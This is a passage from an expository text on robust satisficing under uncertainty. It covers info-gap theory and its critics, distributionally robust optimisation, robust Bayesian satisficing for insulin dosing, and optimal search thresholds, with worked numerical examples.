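Even if the premises are true, they don't single out robust satisficing, because other rules also work without probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues discuss one such rule, choosing the option with the best worst case. They object that the student may be unable to say what the worst case is, and that she is trying to get a good-enough result in many circumstances, not a tolerable one in the worst.

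They also consider a critic who would add robustness to the student's utility function and maximise the total. They answer that the enlarged function would still depend on estimates, and the student could ask how wrong those might be. They don't think this starts an endless series of corrections, because she can build the best function available, check its robustness once and stop. She still has to judge what she knows and what she doesn't.

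Premise 3 is harder to accept. Brown's larger number of biologists is a good reason to choose it only if a departure there is roughly comparable to a departure from Swarthmore. If Brown's three biologists are about to leave together to found a company, Swarthmore, with one, may be the safer choice. Schwartz and colleagues insist that the comparison involves no probability judgements. Counting biologists doesn't require any, but the student still needs some reason to think that the count reflects what might go wrong.

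### Robust around a bad estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, began campaigning against its spread in Australia at the end of 2006. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it a "voodoo decision theory". Ben-Haim recommends the theory for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess, but the calculation begins at that estimate and works outwards. Sniedovich objects that starting from a poor estimate cannot yield a reliable decision.

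Suppose a manufacturer guesses that demand will be 100 units. Plan C meets its target if demand is between 80 and 120, and plan D if demand is between 85 and 1,000. C can tolerate an error of 20 in either direction and D only 15, so C is more robust. Yet if the guess is worthless and demand could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, D meets its target over a range more than twenty times as wide.

Sniedovich describes this as a local analysis. Ben-Haim denied this in 2007, in a reply that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), arguing that the sets of possible errors keep expanding, usually without limit. Sniedovich answered that the size of the largest set makes no difference, because the calculation stops at the first failure. He is right about the mathematics, since the manufacturer would still calculate 20 for C and 15 for D even if demand could reach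 a million.

The objection matters less when a single uncertain number helps or hurts all the options together. The more robust option then succeeds wherever the less robust one does, so a bad estimate doesn't distort the comparison as long as both options meet the target at the estimate. Plan C is an exception because it fails if demand is either too high or too low. A manufacturer considering it could repeat the calculation from several different estimates and check whether C still tolerates the largest error.

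Ben-Haim himself writes that robustness does not measure how wrong the analyst is. A robustness of 20 is a measure of how much error the manufacturer's plan can tolerate. Claiming that the plan will probably succeed requires something more, such as the conditions of a proxy theorem.

### Is it just maximin?

Sniedovich's other main complaint is that the theory isn't new. Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option whose worst result is best. Sniedovich says he proved in 2008 that Ben-Haim's robustness model is a special case of maximin, and that mathematicians had known this type of case since about 1960 as the radius of stability.

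One way to see the connection is to let the decision maker choose both an option $a$ and an error size $h$. Give this pair a score of $h$ if the result meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. Maximin then selects

$$\max_{a,\,h}\ \min_{u \in U(h)} \begin{cases} h & \text{if } R(a,u) \geq r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The worst score is $h$ as long as every possibility in $U(h)$ meets the target, so the best pair is the most robust option and its robustness.

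Ben-Haim replies that the two methods need different information and can lead to different choices. Ordinary maximin requires knowing the largest possible error, which is often what people know least about, and its choice doesn't depend on what result would be adequate. Suppose the error in the A and B example can't exceed one unit. A's worst value is 6 and B's is 7, so maximin selects B. But if the decision maker needs 7.5, A is more robust, and when the proxy theorem applies, A is also more likely to meet that need.

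Ben-Haim and Sniedovich can both be right, because Ben-Haim compares his method with maximin applied to the payoffs, while Sniedovich applies maximin to a specially constructed score. Sniedovich's reduction undermines the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, but it doesn't make choosing A a mistake.

### How to measure an error

The philosopher Jan Sprenger raised a more practical difficulty in a 2010 conference paper quoted in Sniedovich's review. He pointed out that the choice of error measure, such as percentage deviation, is likely to affect the result, and that writers on info-gap theory often make that choice without discussing it.

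In a foraging model by Yohay Carmel and Ben-Haim, an animal has to decide whether to stay where it is feeding or use energy to move. Suppose it has ten hours left and needs 50 units of energy. It expects to gain 10 units an hour if it stays. If it moves, it expects 13 units an hour, but the journey uses 20 units.

| Choice | Expected energy | Largest tolerable error, as a percentage of the hourly rate | Largest tolerable error, in units per hour |
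|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| Move | 110 | 46% | 6 |

Carmel and Ben-Haim measured errors as fractions, which makes staying more robust. If the animal measures errors in units per hour instead, moving is more robust, even though the estimates and the target are the same. The robustness function gives no basis for choosing between the two measures.

In his overview, Ben-Haim comes closest to an answer when he says that the decision maker can learn the right scaling from experience, which takes less information than learning the whole distribution. Someone with a record of past errors could do this, but the record would also help a maximiser shrink the estimates. Someone with no record has little basis for choosing a scale. So robust satisficing is most useful between these cases, when people know which options are more uncertain but not how likely any particular error is. Sprenger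 still thought that local methods were often the only ones available.

### Do people choose this way?

Ben-Haim's notes use robust satisficing to explain some well-known puzzles about human choice. In one of Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn whether white or black wins the prize, and no single estimate for the unknown urn can justify both preferences. A robust satisficer will usually have both preferences if they assign larger errors to the unknown urn and don't demand almost all of the expected payoff.

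Ben-Haim also applies his theory to Maurice Allais's experiment, in which many people, but not all, choose between lotteries in a way that violates expected-utility theory. He derives the violation by assuming that people are unsure about the probabilities. He derives the conforming choices by assuming that people are unsure how much the prizes are worth to them. Because his theory can fit either result, neither is strong evidence for it.

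Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010) made a more demanding comparison in *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, using data from 80 people. Twenty of them judged moving patterns and earned one cent for each correct answer. The other sixty judged whether stars filled more or fewer than half of 100 positions on a screen. The experimenters told everyone to earn as much as possible. Each block of trials lasted four or seven minutes, so people who took longer over each choice made fewer choices, though also fewer mistakes. A delay of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds followed each answer, and in one condition a mistake added another 1.5 seconds.

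The study used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a set level and then answers. A higher level makes the answers slower and more accurate. If $p$ is the error rate, $T$ is the average decision time and $D$ is the total delay between decisions, the reward-maximising trade-off is

$$\frac{T}{D} = \left[\frac{1}{p\ln\frac{1-p}{p}} + \frac{1}{1-2p}\right]^{-1}.$$

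The formula has no adjustable numbers, so the researchers could use a single curve to compare people on tasks of different difficulty. The curve peaks at an error rate of about 17%, where the best decision time is roughly 19% of the delay. The 30% of people who earned the most were close to the curve, while the others generally took too long to decide.

Zacksenhouse and colleagues considered whether the slower people were protecting themselves against misjudging the delay. In their maximin account, a person assumes that the real delay could differ from the estimate by up to a fraction $\alpha$, and maximises the lowest reward rate within that range. The worst case is the longest delay, which makes each trial longer and extra care more worthwhile. When the estimate is accurate, the whole curve rises by a factor of $1+\alpha$. In the robust-satisficing account, a person requires a certain reward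 rate and chooses the level of evidence that achieves it under the largest error in the estimated delay. That curve peaks at an error rate of about 13.5%.

Each account had one adjustable number per group of people. The table shows how many times more probable the data were under the maximin account than under each alternative. The comparison uses only the blocks without penalties for mistakes.

| Alternative | Top 30% of earners | Middle 60% | Bottom 10% | Everyone |
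|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 13.8 |
| Maximising with extra weight on accuracy | 1.1 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 43.5 |
| Maximising the reward rate | 47 | over 10<sup>21</sup> | over 10<sup>6</sup> | over 10<sup>28</sup> |

The data are strong evidence that most of these people weren't maximising their reward rate with accurate estimates, but much weaker evidence for choosing between the remaining explanations. Maximin fitted best, robust satisficing came a fairly close second, and the explanation that people simply cared more about accuracy came third. Similar explanations in which people were uncertain about the quality of the evidence, rather than the delay, fitted worse.

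The fitted values of $\alpha$ are also hard to believe. The middle group's value was 1.02, which would mean people thought the delay might be twice as long as they had estimated. The bottom group's was 5.84, which would mean they allowed for a delay almost seven times as long as their estimate, even though they had been experiencing the real delay for minutes.

People may instead have tried to maximise but misjudged the delay. Zacksenhouse and colleagues argued that such mistakes should put results on both sides of the optimal curve. Only 26% of the middle group's results were below it, and none of the bottom group's were. This counts against random misjudgement, but not against a shared tendency to overestimate the delay. In their formula, a maximiser who thinks the delay is twice its real length behaves exactly like a person who estimates it correctly and sets $\alpha$ to 1.

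The payment scheme was poorly suited to detecting robust satisficing, because every correct answer earned the same amount and participants had no target total to reach. Zacksenhouse and colleagues proposed paying a fixed reward for passing a set score, and testing whether people with a poor sense of time are also the most cautious. The experiment also couldn't show whether caution helps when a model is wrong. The delays stayed constant within each block, so guarding against longer ones only reduced people's earnings.

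## Meeting a target when the data come from a different distribution

Info-gap theory does not specify how to measure a model's error. For the common case in which the model is a record of past observations, *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021) measures the error as the distance between the distribution of those observations and the distribution that will produce the actual outcome. The two distributions can differ because a short record is noisy or because conditions have changed, which statisticians call distribution shift.

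### The fragility of a decision

Long and colleagues work with costs, so lower is better. Let $f(x,z)$ be the cost of decision $x$ when the uncertain quantities, such as demand in several shops, equal $z$. The past data consist of $S$ observations, and the empirical distribution $\hat P$ gives each of them probability $1/S$. A maximiser who treats $\hat P$ as the truth picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the past data. Let $Z_0$ be that lowest average cost.

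A robust satisficer sets a target $\tau$ that is no lower than $Z_0$ and solves

$$\kappa_\tau = \min_{x,\;k \geq 0}\left\{k : \mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)] \leq \tau + k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } P\right\}.$$

Here $P$ ranges over every distribution on the possible values of $z$, and $\Delta(P,\hat P)$ is the distance of $P$ from the past data. The number $k$ limits how far the expected cost can exceed the target for each unit of distance. A decision's fragility is the smallest $k$ for which this limit holds, and the robust satisficer picks the least fragile decision.

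When $P$ equals $\hat P$ the distance is zero, so a decision qualifies only if it meets the target on the past data. The decision maker therefore loses at most $\tau - Z_0$, compared with the maximiser, if the past data turn out to be exactly right.

For the distance, Long and colleagues mainly use the Wasserstein metric,

$$\Delta(P,\hat P) = \inf \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \hat z \rVert,$$

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes $z$ from $P$ with outcomes $\hat z$ from $\hat P$. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If past demand was 10 or 20 equally often and future demand will be 10 or 26 equally often, half the probability has to move by 6, so the distance is 3. Some other measures are undefined when the new distribution includes an outcome, such as 26, that never appeared in the data.

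### A target or a radius

The more established method is distributionally robust optimisation. The decision maker chooses a radius $r$, considers every distribution within that distance of the past data, and picks the decision with the best worst case:

$$\min_x\ \max_{P:\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\leq r}\ \mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)].$$

Suppose a delivery firm is choosing between two contracts. In the past data, contract A costs £100 a day on average and contract B costs £120. Each extra parcel adds £4 under A and £1 under B, and there is no limit to how many parcels might arrive. Because each contract's cost rises linearly with the number of parcels, the worst distribution at a distance of $d$ from the past data is one in which the daily average rises by $d$ parcels.

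| Rise in average daily parcels | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £120 |
| 5 | £120 | £125 |
| 10 | £140 | £130 |
| 20 | £180 | £140 |

Distributionally robust optimisation requires the firm to say how large a rise it wants to guard against. The firm chooses A at a radius of 5 and B at a radius of 10, with the switch at about 6.7. Robust satisficing instead requires the firm to say what average cost it would accept if nothing changed. A target below £120 rules out B. At £120 or more, the firm chooses B because its fragility is 1, while A's is 4.

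A radius of 5 guarantees a cost of at most £120 if the average rises by no more than 5 parcels. It guarantees nothing for larger rises, which the firm ignores when it chooses. A target of £120 guarantees a cost of at most £120 plus £1 for each extra parcel, however many arrive. The firm pays £20 a day more than it needed to if nothing changes, and saves £40 a day if the average rises by 20.

Long and colleagues argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius, since a manager can express it as a percentage above the best past cost. That is plausible when the uncertain quantities are the demands in twenty shops and the radius is an abstract number. But the delivery firm might well find it easier to say how many extra parcels to expect than to choose a target.

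The two methods are closely related. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any radius there is a target at which robust satisficing leads to the same decision. The reverse need not hold. Long and colleagues point out that robust satisficing can produce many more distinct decisions in problems made up of yes-or-no choices, such as picking a route through a network.

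A fixed radius can also lead to odd decisions. Suppose ten shops have had no demand for a product so far, and none could ever sell more than 20 units. Stock costs £1 a unit if ordered in advance and £2 in an emergency. Under distributionally robust optimisation with any radius up to 80 units, the solution is to order nothing in advance, because in the worst case the demand falls in shops that have too little stock to justify the outlay. Under robust satisficing, the solution is to order some stock in advance for any target above zero.

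Fragility also differs from robustness in info-gap theory. At a target of £120, contract A meets the target after a rise of 5 parcels, while B misses it after any rise. A is therefore better by the info-gap measure, and B is better by Long and colleagues' measure. A is safer against small rises if the firm goes bankrupt whenever its average cost exceeds £120, but B limits the damage from large rises if the firm only has to pay for each overrun.

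### Tests on portfolios and stock levels

When Long and colleagues apply their model to investment, it takes the portfolios that meet a target return and a risk limit on the past data and selects the one whose largest holding is smallest. The largest holding matters because an error of a given total size does most harm when it falls entirely on that holding. If the target and the risk limit are loose enough for equal weights to satisfy them, the model selects the 1/N portfolio. Distributionally robust optimisation also leads to equal weights if the radius is large enough.

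They tested the rule on ten artificial stocks with average returns from 2% to 20%, where higher returns came with higher risk. They gave each method 30 or 300 past observations and evaluated its portfolio on 10,000 new ones. The risk limit applied to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. With 30 observations and a limit of 10%, the maximiser's portfolio met the limit on the past data but lost 25% on average in the worst 5% of new cases. Robust satisficing often had smaller losses in those cases than distributionally robust optimisation at the same average return.

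The protection meant accepting a lower return, since equal weights have a true average return of only 11%. Robust satisficing also lost most of its advantage over distributionally robust optimisation with 300 observations and a 10% limit. The methods differed in more than their use of a target or a radius. Distributionally robust optimisation had to satisfy the risk limit for every distribution within the radius, while robust satisficing had to satisfy it only on the past data and could exceed it gradually elsewhere.

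In a second test, 20 shops ordered stock at 10 a unit before knowing demand. They could then move stock between shops or place emergency orders at 30 a unit. Each method used only five past observations. Robust satisficing did better than distributionally robust optimisation, and both did better than the maximiser. The plotted average costs range from roughly 4,900 to 5,200, so the saving in average cost was at most about 6%. The savings were larger in bad cases, with plotted costs at the 90th percentile ranging from roughly 5,200 to 6,000.

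The best targets also depended less on the set-up than the best radii did. Greatly increasing the largest possible demand changed the best range of radii a lot but hardly affected the best range of targets, as a percentage of $Z_0$.

In both tests, the new observations came from the same distribution as the past data. The results therefore show that a target can help against noise in a small sample, as shrinkage can, but they do not test whether it helps when the distribution shifts. Long and colleagues say that distributionally robust optimisation might do better in other problems.

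### Learning while the distribution shifts

A decision maker who faces the same kind of choice repeatedly can learn from the results. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, studied how to choose insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The right dose depends on how much carbohydrate a meal contains, and patients often misjudge this. In each round, an algorithm receives an estimated distribution of the carbohydrate content, picks a dose and then observes the true content and the patient's blood glucose.

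The algorithm, RoBOS, models the unknown effect of each dose with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for untested combinations. It calculates each dose's fragility using the optimistic end of that margin and picks the least fragile dose. The optimism leads it to try doses it has little data on.

Saday and colleagues measure its results in two ways. One is satisficing regret with the target as the threshold. The other, which they call robust satisficing regret, uses a lower standard when the distribution shifts:

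$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(0,\ \tau - \kappa_{\tau,t}\,\Delta(P_t^*,P_t) - \mathbb{E}_{P_t^*}[f(x_t,c)]\right).$$

In this formula, $f$ is a reward, $c$ is the carbohydrate content, $P_t$ is its estimated distribution in round $t$, and $P_t^*$ is its true distribution. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, another way of comparing distributions.

If the reward function is smooth enough and some dose would meet the target under the estimated distribution, the average robust satisficing regret per round falls towards zero, however large the shift is. This guarantee is limited because the standard used to measure the regret falls as the shift grows. The bound on ordinary satisficing regret has an extra term proportional to the sum of all the shifts, so if the shift never shrinks, the algorithm can miss its target in every round.

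The first experiment used an artificial problem in which only the robust satisficing choice reached the target. Distributionally robust optimisation found that choice when the researchers set its radius to the exact size of the shift, but it produced worse choices when the radius was three times too large or three times too small. The problem was well suited to RoBOS, but it shows how much the performance of distributionally robust optimisation can depend on the radius.

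The second experiment used a diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The aim was to keep blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. Distributionally robust optimisation could do better than RoBOS when it was given the exact size of the shift in every round, and did worse when the figure was too high or too low. Saday and colleagues accept that someone who can estimate the shift well may be better off using that estimate, especially if they want the highest total reward.

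*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) replaces the shifting distribution with an opponent. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly and learns only from the options it tries. Here, the learner picks a point, the opponent moves it by up to some unknown distance, and the learner sees a noisy reward at the new point. A strong enough opponent can make learning impossible. If there are only two options, for example, it can switch every choice of the better one to the worse one, so the learner never sees the better one's reward.

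Their first algorithm minimises fragility. The second picks the point that the opponent can move furthest without bringing the reward below the target, which is the info-gap approach. Both are special cases of a rule that guarantees a reward of at least

$$\tau - (\kappa d)^p$$

when the opponent moves the point by a distance $d$. With $p=1$ the guarantee falls in a straight line, as in Long and colleagues' model. As $p$ grows, the permitted shortfall approaches zero for distances below $1/\kappa$ and becomes unlimited beyond that, so the rule approaches the info-gap one. In the contract example, the first rule would choose B at a target of £120 and the second would choose A.

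Saday and colleagues prove a bound on regret that holds without assumptions about the opponent but grows with the size of the attacks. They also prove that average regret per round falls towards zero under certain conditions on the opponent and the target. In their experiments, the new algorithms met the target more reliably than established robust methods, particularly when those methods used the wrong radius.

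### What the guarantees cover

Long and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for small samples. If the past observations are independent draws from the true distribution and extreme values are rare, the probability that the expected cost exceeds $\tau + \kappa_\tau r$ has an upper bound that falls exponentially with the number of observations, though slowly if there are many uncertain quantities.

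Sim and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a rule for setting the target. For rewards, they suggest

$$\tau = \hat Z - \chi\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt S},$$

where $\hat Z$ is the best average reward on the past data, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards from that best decision, and $\chi$ reflects how cautious the decision maker is. If the best decision earned £1,000 a week on average over 36 weeks, with a standard deviation of £300, then $\chi = 1$ gives a target of £950. After 144 weeks with the same figures the target would be £975. The accepted loss shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate, which makes sense for noise but removes the protection against a lasting shift.

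A 2024 paper gave the first guarantee for robust satisficing in a shifted environment. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, identify two weaknesses in that guarantee. First, its allowance for sampling error shrinks very slowly when there are many uncertain quantities; with ten, halving the allowance takes about 1,000 times as much data. Second, relaxing the target only loosens the guarantee, so the decision maker accepts a loss without any certified gain in robustness.

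Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that includes the gain. Let $P_S$ be the distribution that produced the $n$ past observations, $P_T$ the distribution in which the decision maker will use the decision, and $J_S$ the lowest expected cost achievable under $P_S$. If $\varepsilon = \tau - Z_0$ is the accepted loss, their result rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[f(\hat x,z)] \leq J_S + \varepsilon + \kappa_\tau\,\Delta(P_S,P_T) + \text{sampling error},$$

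with high probability. Relaxing the target raises $\varepsilon$ but can lower $\kappa_\tau$. The sampling error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ however many uncertain quantities there are, so halving it takes only four times as much data.

The proof assumes that the uncertain quantities stay within a bounded region, that costs have a fixed upper limit, and that no decision's cost changes by more than $L$ for each unit of change in $z$. It also assumes that the past observations are independent and that the set of possible decisions is not too complex. Li and colleagues expect that they could relax the assumption that the uncertain quantities are bounded.

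For the maximiser, the corresponding guarantee replaces $\varepsilon + \kappa_\tau\Delta(P_S,P_T)$ with $L\,\Delta(P_S,P_T)$. Apart from sampling error, robust satisficing has the better guarantee when

$$\Delta(P_S,P_T) > \frac{\varepsilon}{L-\kappa_\tau}.$$

For the two contracts, this is a rise of more than $20/(4-1)$, or about 6.7 parcels, the point where their costs cross. In general, though, these are upper limits on cost, and the method with the smaller limit won't necessarily have the lower cost.

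One of Li and colleagues' examples, put in farming terms, shows the difference. A farmer has a contract for exactly one tonne of grain, and her loss is the gap between that and her harvest. Her field has always yielded one tonne, so a maximiser would plant all of it. If she accepts a loss of 0.6 tonnes, she would plant 40% of it under robust satisficing.

| Actual yield of the whole field | Cost if she plants all of it | Cost if she plants 40% |
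|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

Planting less does better once the yield exceeds about 1.43 tonnes, although the guarantees favour it only for yields above 2. If the yield falls, planting less is always worse. Under distributionally robust optimisation, she would plant the whole field for any radius below 1 and nothing for any radius above 1.

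### Tests with a real shift

The decision maker needs to know something about the shift to choose a sensible target or radius. Li and colleagues compare the methods when the decision maker knows either the size of the shift or its direction.

Decision-makers who know only the size of the shift can use it as the radius. Li and colleagues then set the target to the worst expected cost of the maximiser's decision within that radius. In this case, distributionally robust optimisation has the better guarantee. If decision-makers know the direction but have to guess the size, robust satisficing has the better guarantee when the guess is much too low. A guess of at most a fraction $1-\kappa_\tau/L$ of the true size is low enough. When the guess is correct or too high, neither guarantee is always better. These comparisons also assume that costs change smoothly with the decision and rise more and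 more steeply as it moves away from the best decision for the old distribution.

In their first test, a seller stocks two products before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1, while each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Past demand averaged 50 units for each product, and the seller can stock 105 units in all. The researchers shifted average demand by a known amount in 500 random directions. Overall, robust satisficing did worse than both distributionally robust optimisation and the maximiser, and its results got worse as the shift grew. One likely reason is that a larger shift also loosened the target.

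When the researchers fixed the direction of the change in demand and made the seller guess its size, the results depended heavily on the direction. Both robust methods tended to stock more of the second product, because running out of it costs more. If demand rose mainly for that product and the guess was much too low, both could do better than the maximiser, and robust satisficing could do best. If demand rose mainly for the first product, robust satisficing quickly got worse as the guess increased.

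The next experiment returned to the problem of stocking several shops, this time with ten shops and a real increase in demand. The methods used the true spread of the increase across the shops but only a guess at its size. Emergency orders cost 30 a unit, and advance orders cost 5, 10 or 20. When advance orders were cheap and the guess was far too low, robust satisficing had a lower average cost than distributionally robust optimisation. As the guess rose above the true size, robust satisficing ordered steadily more and could cost more than the maximiser. Distributionally robust optimisation overstocked even more than robust satisficing when advance orders cost 5, but less when they cost 20, and then it could do better.

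## Searching at a cost with a threshold that may be wrong

When examining each option takes money or time, even a maximiser stops before seeing them all. If the distribution of options is known and doesn't change, the best stopping rule is itself a threshold. Maximisers and satisficers can then follow the same kind of rule, so the important questions are where the threshold comes from and how much an error in it worsens the result.

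Suppose someone is selling a boat. Offers are uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely, and each new offer costs 0.02 in advertising. (If one unit is £100,000, an offer of 0.8 is £80,000 and each new offer costs £2,000.) There is no limit on the number of offers. If the seller already has an offer of $t$, one more look improves on it by an average of

$$\int_t^1 (x-t)\,dx = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

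Another look is worthwhile only while this exceeds 0.02, so the seller should accept any offer of 0.8 or more. Economists call this level the reservation value. The seller can also expect to end up with this amount after paying for the advertising, because accepting an offer at exactly that level is worth the same as continuing.

The textbook chapter *Search* derives the corresponding rule for a buyer. If prices are uniform between $a$ and $b$ and each look costs $c$, the buyer should accept any price up to $a + \sqrt{2c(b-a)}$. The square root reduces the effect of mistakes about the cost. If the boat seller's looks really cost 0.04 each, a threshold of 0.8 still yields 0.70, while the best threshold yields 0.717.

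In 1970, McCall, in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, applied the theory of optimal stopping to unemployed workers, whose main cost is time. Border, in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, gives a short argument for why their best rule is a threshold. The value of accepting a job rises with the wage, while the value of rejecting it and searching again doesn't depend on the wage at all. The two are therefore equal at a single wage $w^*$, and the worker should accept anything above it. If the worker receives $b$ a week while unemployed, and a pound next week is worth $\beta$ pounds today, then

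$$w^* = b + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\int_{w^*}^{\infty}(w-w^*)\,dF(w),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of wage offers.

### Boxes with different contents

The economist Martin Weitzman extended the idea to options that differ in advance. Each option is a closed box with its own opening cost and its own distribution of possible values. The searcher can open as many boxes as they like but keeps only one prize. *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) gives the condition for a box's reservation value, which without any discounting for delay is the $z_i$ that solves

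$$c_i = \int_{z_i}^{\infty}(x-z_i)\,dF_i(x).$$

The searcher should open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose two boxes each cost 1 to open. Box A contains 6 for certain, so its reservation value is 5. Box B contains 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 4, but its reservation value is 15. Opening B first yields 7 on average, and opening A first yields 6.8. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case from Weitzman by the information that the riskier box provides. Finding 20 in B makes it unnecessary to open A, whereas someone who opens A first will still open B.

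The integral covers only values above $z_i$, so errors about poor outcomes don't affect the reservation value. If every offer for the boat below 0.8 were really 0, the best threshold and its yield would both still be 0.8. Errors about the best outcomes do change the reservation value, and such outcomes may be so rare that the searcher has few examples to learn from.

If B's real chance of containing 20 is 0.05, the searcher should open only A and receive 5. A searcher who still believes the chance is 0.2 opens B first and receives 4.75 on average. The loss is small because the searcher sees what B contains before deciding what to keep, unlike the farmer, who plants a seed variety based on a noisy estimate. With ten boxes like B, the same mistake would reduce the average result to about 3.

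### The cost of a wrong threshold

If the boat seller uses a threshold of $t$, the offers they accept average $(1+t)/2$, and they need an average of $1/(1-t)$ looks to find one. The yield is therefore

$$Y(t) = \frac{1+t}{2} - \frac{0.02}{1-t}.$$

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 |
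| 0.95 | 20 | 0.575 |

The yield changes little near the best threshold. Anything from 0.70 to about 0.87 gives the seller within about 2% of the maximum. Further away, it matters whether the threshold is too high or too low. If $d$ is the distance from the threshold to the highest possible offer, the loss compared with the best threshold is

$$\frac{(d-0.2)^2}{2d}.$$

Because $d$ is in the denominator, setting the threshold too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. A threshold that is 0.1 too high costs the seller three times as much as one that is 0.1 too low. With a threshold of 0.99, the seller would spend an average of 2 on advertising to sell a boat for less than 1.

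The seller's model can also be wrong about the offers. Suppose offers are still uniform, but the highest possible offer isn't 1. A maximiser who believes it is 1 uses a threshold of 0.8, which the table compares with a threshold of 0.7.

| Highest possible offer | Yield with threshold 0.8 | Yield with threshold 0.7 | Best possible yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never sells | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
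| 1 | 0.80 | 0.783 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The lower threshold loses 0.017 if the model is right. It gains 0.04 if the real maximum is 0.9, and it prevents an endless search if the maximum is 0.8. But it does worse if the market is better than the seller thinks, so settling for less helps only when the seller is too optimistic.

A seller who knows only that the model might be wrong has a reason to set the threshold slightly low, because a threshold that is too high loses more than one that is too low by the same amount. If the highest offer is equally likely to be 0.9, 1 or 1.1, the best fixed threshold is about 0.76, although the highest offer still averages 1. A maximiser who included this uncertainty in the model would choose the same threshold.

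The seller could also lower the threshold after repeated failures, as Simon suggested, for example from 0.8 to 0.7 after ten unsuccessful looks. If the original model was right, they lose only 0.002 on average, because they rarely reach the eleventh look. If offers reach only 0.8, they waste 0.2 on the first ten looks but end up with 0.39 on average.

### Learning the distribution while searching

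In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, Rothschild (1974) dropped the assumption that the searcher knows the distribution. Each offer is then both something the searcher can accept and evidence about what other offers will be like.

This second role can make a threshold the wrong kind of rule. Suppose the boat seller thinks the market is either weak, with every buyer offering 0.3, or strong, with 10% of buyers offering 0.5 and 90% offering 0.9. An offer of 0.3 means the market is weak, so the seller should accept it because no better offer will come. An offer of 0.5 means the market is strong, so the seller should refuse it because the next buyer will probably offer 0.9. The best rule therefore accepts 0.3 and refuses 0.5, which no single threshold can do.

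A threshold is still the right kind of rule if a better offer never raises the value of continuing by more than it raises the value of stopping. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, including when the searcher can choose between different kinds of option.

To see how much learning is worth, suppose offers are uniform and their maximum is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. The seller cannot return to earlier offers, and each look costs 0.02 as before. Any offer above 0.8 proves that the maximum is 1, and the seller should accept it. Each offer below 0.8 is evidence for the lower maximum, because such offers are 1.25 times as likely when the maximum is 0.8 as when it is 1. If the seller correctly updates the probabilities of the two maximums, the best threshold falls from 0.69 for the first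 offer to 0.66 for the fifth and 0.63 for the tenth.

| What the seller does | Average yield |
|---|---|
| Uses the best fixed threshold, 0.66 | 0.693 |
| Learns from each offer | 0.694 |
| Knows the maximum from the start | 0.711 |

Here a seller who learns during the search does almost no better than one who uses a sensible fixed threshold, partly because most searches end before the seller has learned much. Learning would help more if the possible markets differed more, or if the seller had many boats to sell.

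Learning also doesn't protect a seller whose list of possible markets is wrong. If the highest offer is 0.6, the seller becomes almost certain that it is 0.8. The threshold settles at about 0.62, so the seller never accepts anything. A cruder seller who lowered the threshold after every few failures would eventually sell the boat.

Searchers can also learn a good threshold without learning the distribution. In Evans, Evans and McGough's *Learning When to Say No* (2019), simulated workers face McCall's problem and estimate just one quantity, the value of waiting for another offer. They revise this estimate over time, and their decisions eventually become optimal. Until then, their thresholds can be out of date. If unemployment benefits or the typical wage suddenly rises, fully informed workers immediately become choosier, and unemployment jumps. Among workers who are still learning, it jumps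 less or not at all.

### Simple search rules in simulations

In *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion*, Todd and Miller simulated the search for a partner. In their basic version, a searcher meets 100 people in random order, with values from 1 to 100, and cannot go back to anyone. The searcher lets a certain number pass, remembers the best, and then accepts the next person who is better. If nobody better appears, the searcher has to take the last person. Todd and Miller ran each rule on 10,000 random sequences.

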